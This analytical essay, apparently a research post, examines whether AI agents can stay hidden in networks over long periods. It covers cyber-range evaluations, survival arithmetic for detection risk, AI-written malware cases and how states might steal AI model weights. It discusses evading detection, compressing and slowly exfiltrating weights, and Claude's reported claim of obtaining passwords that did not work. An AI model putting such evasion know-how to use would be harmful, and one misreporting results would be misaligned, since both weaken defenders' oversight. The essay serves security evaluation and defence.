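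The scoring doesn't measure stealth well. An agent earns credit for a machine by leaving a marker file on it, which proves that the agent controlled the machine at some point. Liu and colleagues describe no deduction for alerts, so two agents could get the same score even if one set off 50 alerts and the other none. An alert can still hurt an agent's score if the simulated defender responds by interrupting the agent, but the published success rates don't separate these interruptions from ordinary failures.

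Each run ended after 500 steps or two hours. The six systems averaged between 81 and 111 minutes per run, so some runs probably hit the time limit. Patience can't help much in a two-hour test, because an agent that waited until the next morning to look like an ordinary employee would score worse than one that scanned the whole network at once.

### The UK's undefended ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models, often before release. Its first two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, are small networks in which the agent starts with access. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

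Neither range had defenders. AISI wrote that models were not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts, and that it therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Each run could process up to 100 million tokens of text, and AISI thought a larger budget would have improved the results further.

AISI's best-known measure, the "time horizon", estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can do reliably. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. The measure is easy to confuse with dwell time, but completing the longest task in the set, which takes an expert 12 hours, doesn't show that a model can remain in a network for 12 hours while somebody is looking for it.

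### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and planted no route for an attacker to find. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, where they started without an account.

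OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on the common scaffold in CyberPersistBench, so that benchmark's results probably understate what the best models can do now.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which might refer to its fastest run.

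Zero Energy had better defences than AISI's earlier ranges, including automatic endpoint protection. But it had no security operations centre, the team that watches alerts in a large organisation, and no people or AI agents responded to the intrusion. An alert could hinder the attacking agent only if the software itself blocked the action.

That limitation matters more than usual here because the models succeeded by experimenting. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving, which seems right. But experiments on a live network often fail, and failures tend to leave traces, some of which a security team might have noticed over 15 hours.

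AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about problem-solving, since bigger budgets, better scaffolding or a human guide could all improve the results. As a statement about real intrusions it is more doubtful, because several conditions made the test easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
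- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first compromising the machines that face the outside.

Peter Haigh is deputy technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the results don't provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

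| Test | Do defenders respond? | Do alerts lower the score? | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's challenges | Security software in some; no responding team described | No deduction described | 30 commands |
| AgentCyberRange | A simulated defender in some networks | Only if the defender gets in the way | 500 steps or two hours |
| The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | No | No | Up to 100 million tokens |
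| Zero Energy | Automatic protection only | Only if the software blocks something | Median of 15.4 or 42.6 hours, depending on the model |

Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage is about 190 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, so even the longest of these tests measures gaining access rather than keeping it.

### Ranges where somebody fights back

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an AI attacker that operates in the same environments with and without AI defenders. This comparison can show how much an active defender reduces the attacker's success, much as CyberPersistBench did for fixed security controls.

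*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests the defenders instead. The test network has simulated employees who exchange emails and open files, and a simulated administrator who occasionally connects to machines and runs commands. This background activity matters in any test of stealth because an intruder is much easier to spot on a network where nothing else is happening.

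But the attacker in that range, an automated tool called Lore, starts from a machine that the defending agents can't see or touch, so they can never expel it completely. This is a sensible way to give defenders a steady supply of attacks to practise on, but it guarantees that the attacker persists. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker would have kept its foothold in a network where defenders could search every machine.

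### The arithmetic of a long stay

Short tests can make stealth look easier than it is, because small risks accumulate. If a foothold has the same chance *p* of detection every day, the chance that it lasts *t* days is:

S(t) = (1 − p)^t

| Daily chance of detection | Lasts 90 days | Lasts 122 days | Lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 29% | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 54% | 16% |
| 0.19% | 84% | 79% | 50% |
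| 0.1% | 91% | 89% | 69% |

An agent whose footholds each have a 1% daily risk of detection would pass a one-day test 99 times out of 100, but almost all of its footholds would be gone within a year. For a foothold to have an even chance of lasting a year, the daily risk must be about 0.19%, or roughly one detection in 530 days.

If human intruders faced a constant risk of detection, Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage would imply a daily risk of about 0.57%, and the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days would imply about 0.25%. Both calculations leave out intruders whom nobody has found, so the true risks for human spies may well be lower.

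A tester who wants to show that an agent's risk is below 0.19% needs a great deal of observation. With no detections in *n* days, the usual standard of 95% confidence requires:

(1 − 0.0019)^n ≤ 0.05

This gives an *n* of about 1,580 days. If the true risk were 0.19% or more, a clean record that long would occur at most one time in 20. The days can come from several parallel runs, so watching 13 separate networks for 122 days each would be enough.

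Even a very stealthy agent would probably fail this test. If its true daily risk of detection were 0.1%, about half the target, it would have only a 21% chance of going 1,580 days undetected. A single detection would raise the requirement to about 2,500 days, though it wouldn't prove that the agent is bad. Researchers would need several thousand days of observation to have a fair chance of confirming that an agent can stay undetected for a year.

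The networks and the people defending them would cost more than the model. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour in Zero Energy. At that rate, 1,580 days of continuous work would cost about $410,000, and an agent that spent most of its time waiting would cost far less.

### Why the real risk changes

In a real intrusion, the daily risk depends on what the intruder is doing. It is probably highest while the intruder is breaking in, exploring and taking data, and lower while a foothold sits idle. A test that covers only the first day could therefore overstate the average risk of a long stay. The general formula multiplies a separate chance for each day:

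S(t) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

Events outside the intruder's control also change the risk. A security company may publicly describe the implant, which lets every victim search for it at the same time. Footholds that share the same code or servers would then fail together, so 13 networks might provide much less independent evidence than the calculation assumes. A victim might also replace a server, hire a more attentive administrator or begin an investigation for an unrelated reason.

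Differences between networks can distort the arithmetic even more. Suppose half the networks in a group have a 2% daily risk and the other half 0.1%. The average on the first day is 1.05%, and applying that rate to every network predicts that about 2% of footholds will last a year. The true figure is about 35%, because nearly 70% of those in the poorly watched half survive.

After a year, almost all the remaining footholds would be in the poorly watched networks. Someone who studied only those footholds might conclude that the intruder was exceptionally stealthy, when most had lasted because the intruder happened to pick victims with weak monitoring. BRICKSTORM's operators improved their odds by deliberately choosing poorly monitored appliances. A test in which the researchers choose the machine leaves out this decision, which may be the most valuable one an operator makes.

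For the same reason, testers can't replace long runs with many short ones. If risk were constant, 1,580 one-day runs would provide as much evidence as 13 runs of 122 days. In practice, the one-day runs would give a very good estimate of the risk on day one but almost no information about month four.

### Why long tests are rare

The most obvious reason public tests leave out long-term access is the time and money a suitable range would require. According to The Jakarta Post, Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A range for testing long-term access would need all of that plus months of maintenance and a working security team. It would also need the capacity to run many copies at once, because a four-month test of one agent in one network yields only 122 days of evidence.

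Limited time is a related problem for anyone who tests models before release. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how the institute builds its tests, explains that AISI often gets only a short time with a new model. Developers are unlikely to delay a release for four months to see whether an agent stays hidden. AISI could continue testing after release, but if capabilities keep doubling about every 4.7 months, the tested model would be almost one doubling behind the newest models by the time the results were ready.

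Realism is harder to achieve. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* criticises traditional benchmarks for using isolated tasks that miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way its steps depend on one another. Zero Energy addresses some of these gaps, but Help Net Security notes that it had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in most organisations. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services.

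Defenders are the hardest part to simulate. A security team that knows it is being tested will look harder than usual, and one that sees an attack every week will soon learn what to look for. Researchers could avoid this by running the agent in a working company's network with permission from a few senior people, without telling the security team. But a mistake by the agent could then damage a real business, and few companies would accept that risk.

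Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from existing tests. DeepMind keeps its challenges private for a good reason, but nobody outside the company can check what its operational security tasks required. Liu and colleagues released their ranges, so other researchers can inspect and rerun them, but future models may have been trained on the answers. Governments that test agents for their own intelligence services have obvious reasons not to publish anything.

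Publication can also be dangerous, because a detailed report on an agent that stayed hidden for four months would show other intruders which behaviour defenders had missed. Testers can reduce the risk by publishing the length of each stay and the number of detections, and sharing the methods only with defenders. Readers would then have to trust the testers' description of how hard the defenders had searched.

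Existing ranges could provide some of the missing evidence more cheaply. Zero Energy's endpoint protection may have recorded alerts during the successful runs, and Liu and colleagues have logs of the honeypots their agents triggered. Publishing counts of both alongside the success rates would show whether newer models are becoming harder to detect as well as more capable. An experienced security team could also review the logs without knowing which ones came from an attack and say when it would have started an investigation.

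## What public cases can show about state intruders seeking model weights

Some real intrusions last for years, so they could provide the long-term evidence that cyber ranges lack. But outsiders learn about an intrusion only if a defender catches it, someone leaks the details or the makers of the malware publish them. A state trying to steal an AI company's best models would work hard to prevent all three, so the public cases may be a poor guide to what it could do.

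### How AI-written malware becomes public

BlackMamba and PromptLock are public because researchers made them. Several other well-documented cases became public because the people behind them were careless. VoidLink's developer left a folder open on a server, and the group behind GTG-1002 sent its work through Claude, where Anthropic could see it. A developer who secured the server and ran a model on private hardware would have avoided both mistakes.

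Suppose careless and careful developers each produce 100 AI-written implants, and 20% of the careless developers' implants and 2% of the careful developers' become public. Of the 22 public cases, 20, or about 91%, would come from careless developers, even though careful developers wrote half of all the implants. The faults in VoidLink and in APT36's tools are therefore weak evidence about how well a model can write an implant for someone who checks the result.

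Defenders can also find an AI-written implant without realising that a model wrote it. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, explains that compiling a program removes the kind of comments that pointed to a model in Slopoly, and that deliberate disguise can make the remaining code hard to read. Analysts may well have attributed some AI-written implants to human authors.

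Kaye says that in her current job she hasn't, as far as she knows, taken apart any malware written entirely by AI. That could be because such malware is rare, but she also focuses on advertising fraud and may have seen some without recognising it.

Publicity distorts the record in the other direction, because a security company gets more attention for reporting the first AI implant of some kind than for reporting another ordinary implant. This may help explain the run of "first-ever" reports in 2025. Public reports probably exaggerate how common AI-written malware is and understate how good the best of it is.

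### What missing cases can tell us

Check Point Research ended its January analysis of VoidLink by asking how many other sophisticated frameworks developers had built with AI without leaving any trace of it. In March, it argued that the observable evidence underrepresents developers who combine expertise with a disciplined way of working. Most of that evidence comes from criminal forums, where people tend to ask a model for malware as if they were typing into a search engine. The more skilled and disciplined developers "leave far fewer traces in open forums".

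The argument is sound about forums. Government developers have little reason to ask strangers for advice, whether or not they use AI, so silence on the forums is almost no evidence of what governments are doing. But the argument doesn't show that the hidden frameworks exist. According to Check Point, solid evidence of AI-generated malware before VoidLink came mainly from inexperienced criminals or from tools that copied existing open-source malware. The public record would look the same whether experts were hiding their use of AI or hadn't found much use for it.

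There is better reason to think that state operations in general go unreported. The research organisation RAND interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Many of the national security experts among them said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this claim, and it covers state attacks of every kind, not only those that used AI.

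RAND also writes that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled groups that pursue a target over a long period, go undiscovered for years. The study it cites is about how long zero-day flaws last, not how long intruders stay undetected. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage suggests shorter stays, at least among intruders who were found.

How strongly a lack of public cases suggests that none exist depends on how often hidden cases come to light. Suppose state groups are using 20 well-hidden AI-written implants, each with a 2% chance of becoming public this year. The chance that none becomes public is about 67% (0.98²⁰). If no such implants existed, a year without a public case would be certain. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely at the start of the year should be only 60% confident that the implants don't exist after a year without a public case.

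If each of the 20 implants instead had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance of a year with no public cases would be about 1% (0.8²⁰), and the same person should end that year about 99% confident that there were no implants. Nobody knows the real rate, so for now the lack of public cases is compatible with both hidden success and no success.

### Three readings of the same cases

Check Point Research says AI has already changed how developers build implants. It wrote in March 2026 that AI-assisted malware development had reached "operational maturity", and VoidLink is its best evidence. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly described the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by intruders. In one of its examples, APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a program probably meant to manage a network of relay devices, which support long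 intrusions by hiding where the intruder's traffic comes from.

Evidence that intruders use AI a lot is easier to find than evidence that it helps them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. But Anthropic had banned all 832 for malicious cyber activity, so the figure doesn't show how common this is among intruders in general. It also doesn't show how much of the malware worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental".

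Britain's NCSC thinks AI mainly makes skilled people faster. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, and was unlikely to create new ones. The NCSC also thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. Kaye similarly describes AI as a way to make malware developers' jobs easier. VoidLink fits this view, because its developer still had to test and revise it.

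Google reported fully automated website attacks in November 2026, so part of the NCSC's forecast may already be out of date. It is debatable whether such noisy attacks count as advanced, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh was still cautious about stealth after the Zero Energy results in December.

Other researchers think that reports of AI malware, or at least particular ones, are exaggerated. Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 were already widely available, and Toby Lewis of Darktrace called PromptLock generic ransomware. The best evidence for their view is Mandiant's judgement that 2025 wasn't the year AI directly caused breaches. The sceptics are right that several headlines were exaggerated. But VoidLink's development files and the Gemini CLI botnet's logs are too detailed to dismiss as publicity, and Mandiant's judgement doesn't cover anything after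 2025.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because people who hold them are often talking about different things. In February 2026, Check Point's researchers called AI-driven malware largely experimental, referring mostly to malware that uses a model while it runs. A month later, they called AI-assisted development mature, referring to writing code.

The views lead to different predictions. If AI has changed implant development, defenders should find more new implants and less reused code. If it mainly saves time, the same groups should run more operations in familiar ways. If the reports are exaggerated, neither the implants nor the number of operations should change much. Even many new implants, though, wouldn't show that intruders were staying hidden for longer.

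### Who could steal a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions, given enough computing power and some knowledge of how the model is built. RAND sorts possible thieves into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), each defined by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
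|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
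| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND's update in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) repeats these definitions unchanged. The times in the table cover whole operations, so they aren't dwell times. For example, an OC4 team could spend eleven months preparing and one night inside. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

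AI makes the classes harder to apply because they measure work by the number of people doing it. With good enough agents, ten criminals might do as much technical work as 100 people. They still wouldn't have an intelligence agency's legal cover, ability to intercept communications or officers who can recruit an employee, so AI could move them only part of the way towards OC4.

A leading state may gain less from code that is cheaper to write. RAND points out that states build their tools in advance and reuse them in many operations, so one more attack costs them much less than it would a newcomer.

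RAND also describes five levels of security, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. It judged the fifth level impossible to achieve in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about defence against amateurs but not about defence against states. Some thought the third level would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives more reason for hope about one part of the problem. It describes a data centre that companies could build now, with proven technology, to run finished models if they accept limited connectivity and fixed software. This might protect a model in use, but researchers would find it hard to develop the next model there.

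### When theft takes months

An intruder stealing model weights has to stay hidden only long enough to find the weights and copy them out, whereas a spy reading a ministry's mail wants to keep reading it. Once the last file has left, discovering the intruder no longer prevents the theft.

Finding the weights could take up much of an intruder's time in the network. RAND considers five environments where a company may need to protect a model, from the training system to copies that run on a customer's premises. A careful company keeps the weights on a few monitored systems and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. An intruder who starts with an ordinary employee's laptop has to learn who can reach those systems and how, much as Volt Typhoon studies its targets' staff and habits.

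Copying can also be slow because the files are large. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes of storage. The time needed is the file size divided by the transfer rate. The table uses an illustrative two-terabyte model and a compressed copy a quarter of that size.

| Average rate | Full copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
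| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

At the slowest rate, the full copy would take longer than the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data. If the risk of detection were a constant 1% per day, the intruder would have about a 16% chance of finishing the full copy and a 63% chance of finishing the compressed one.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a similar calculation, roughly calibrated to GPT-4, to argue that compression makes theft easier. It also assumes a fixed daily chance of detection, which keeps the arithmetic simple. But a faster transfer is usually easier to notice, so a real thief would have to choose between leaving sooner and attracting less attention.

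Companies can make that choice harder by limiting outgoing traffic. Anthropic did this as part of ASL-3, a set of safeguards for its more capable models. It expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Anthropic designed these measures against non-state attackers, so it doesn't promise that they would stop OC4 or OC5.

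RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) helps explain why both positions are reasonable. Weights are large and a model's normal output is fairly predictable, which helps defenders. But a popular model answers an enormous number of legitimate requests every day, and a thief can hide stolen weights in that traffic.

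A state that always wants the newest model also has to keep its access or regain it later. At the pace AISI estimated for growth in AI's cyber abilities, a stolen model would be about two and a half doublings behind after a year. That gap matters much more to a government trying to keep up with the leading companies than to one that wants a single capable model without safeguards.

### When a short stay is enough

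A thief can be quick if someone else has already provided access to the weights. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, including bribing employees, finding a less secure copy of the weights and getting physical access to the equipment. An employee who is allowed to copy the weights doesn't need an implant, and an intruder who has that employee's account might need only an afternoon to copy them over a fast connection.

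Some secrets are also much smaller than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. Some of these can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence, or gathering information from people, the most serious threat. This includes information that employees reveal by accident.

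A long-lasting implant might be more useful for stealing research insights than for stealing weights. Researchers discuss new ideas every week, and an intruder with access to their messages could keep collecting those ideas without moving large files. Traffic limits designed to protect terabytes of weights would do little to stop this.

### What cheaper code would change

AI-written code would help with the software a particular intrusion needs, such as an implant for an unusual server or a replacement after a defender finds the first one. VoidLink makes this plausible, but the saving would be limited. In cost estimates by Google's security experts, weaponization and installation together averaged about 39% of the total, so if AI halved both, the average attack would cost about 20% less. A state prepared to spend up to $1 billion on an operation probably wouldn't need that saving to go ahead.

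Code is also only part of the infrastructure. APT27's program appears to manage mobile Wi-Fi devices and routers, but someone still has to obtain them and replace the ones that defenders block. A model can write such a program much more easily than it can acquire the devices.

The hardest decisions in a long theft are which engineer's account to use, how quickly to copy the weights and when an odd alert means it's time to stop. These decisions depend on knowledge of the particular company. An AI agent might learn enough from inside the network to make them well, and it can wait with little difficulty. But a state that has spent a year getting into an AI company would take a considerable risk by letting an agent make them, given that in the GTG-1002 campaign Claude reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

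An AI company is also an awkward target for attackers who depend on commercial models. A spy who used Claude to break into Anthropic would be sending the plan to Anthropic. Running a model privately avoids this, but Check Point Research found that criminals who tried it were mostly disappointed. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive".

Those criminals were discussing budgets of $5,000 to $50,000, so their experience is a poor guide to what a government could do. In 2025, NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. If so, the users who benefit most are also the least likely to appear in a provider's logs or on a forum.

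### What would change the assessment

Incident reports would be much more useful if they gave the date of first entry, the date of discovery and the evidence for any use of AI. Governments already have some of this information. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that about 75% had links to states. Publishing the dwell times for those 150 or so incidents, even without the victims' names, would give a far better baseline than a handful of famous cases. If AI-written implants lasted longer than hand-written ones on similar machines, that would be the first direct evidence that AI helps intruders keep their access.

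Researchers could also measure how often analysts miss AI's involvement by giving them compiled programs, some written by people and some by models, without saying which is which. Analysts who did well could then re-examine implants from past espionage cases. If analysts did no better than chance, the small number of known AI-written implants would be very weak evidence of how many exist.

Published searches that found nothing would help too. Thorough, independent searches of several AI companies would have a real chance of catching hidden long-term intruders, so if they found none, the absence of public cases would be stronger evidence against such intrusions. The investigators would have to say which machines they examined and how far back the logs went, since BRICKSTORM's operators often stayed in victims' networks longer than the victims kept logs.

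An AI company could run the most direct test on its own network. RAND already recommends that companies facing state attackers try to steal their own weights. A company could store a worthless file the size of a model and have an AI agent try to steal it from a foothold elsewhere in the network, without telling the security team. Experienced human operators would separately make the same attempt. After several months, the company could publish how much of the file the agent and the human operators had each taken, and how long the security team took to notice.
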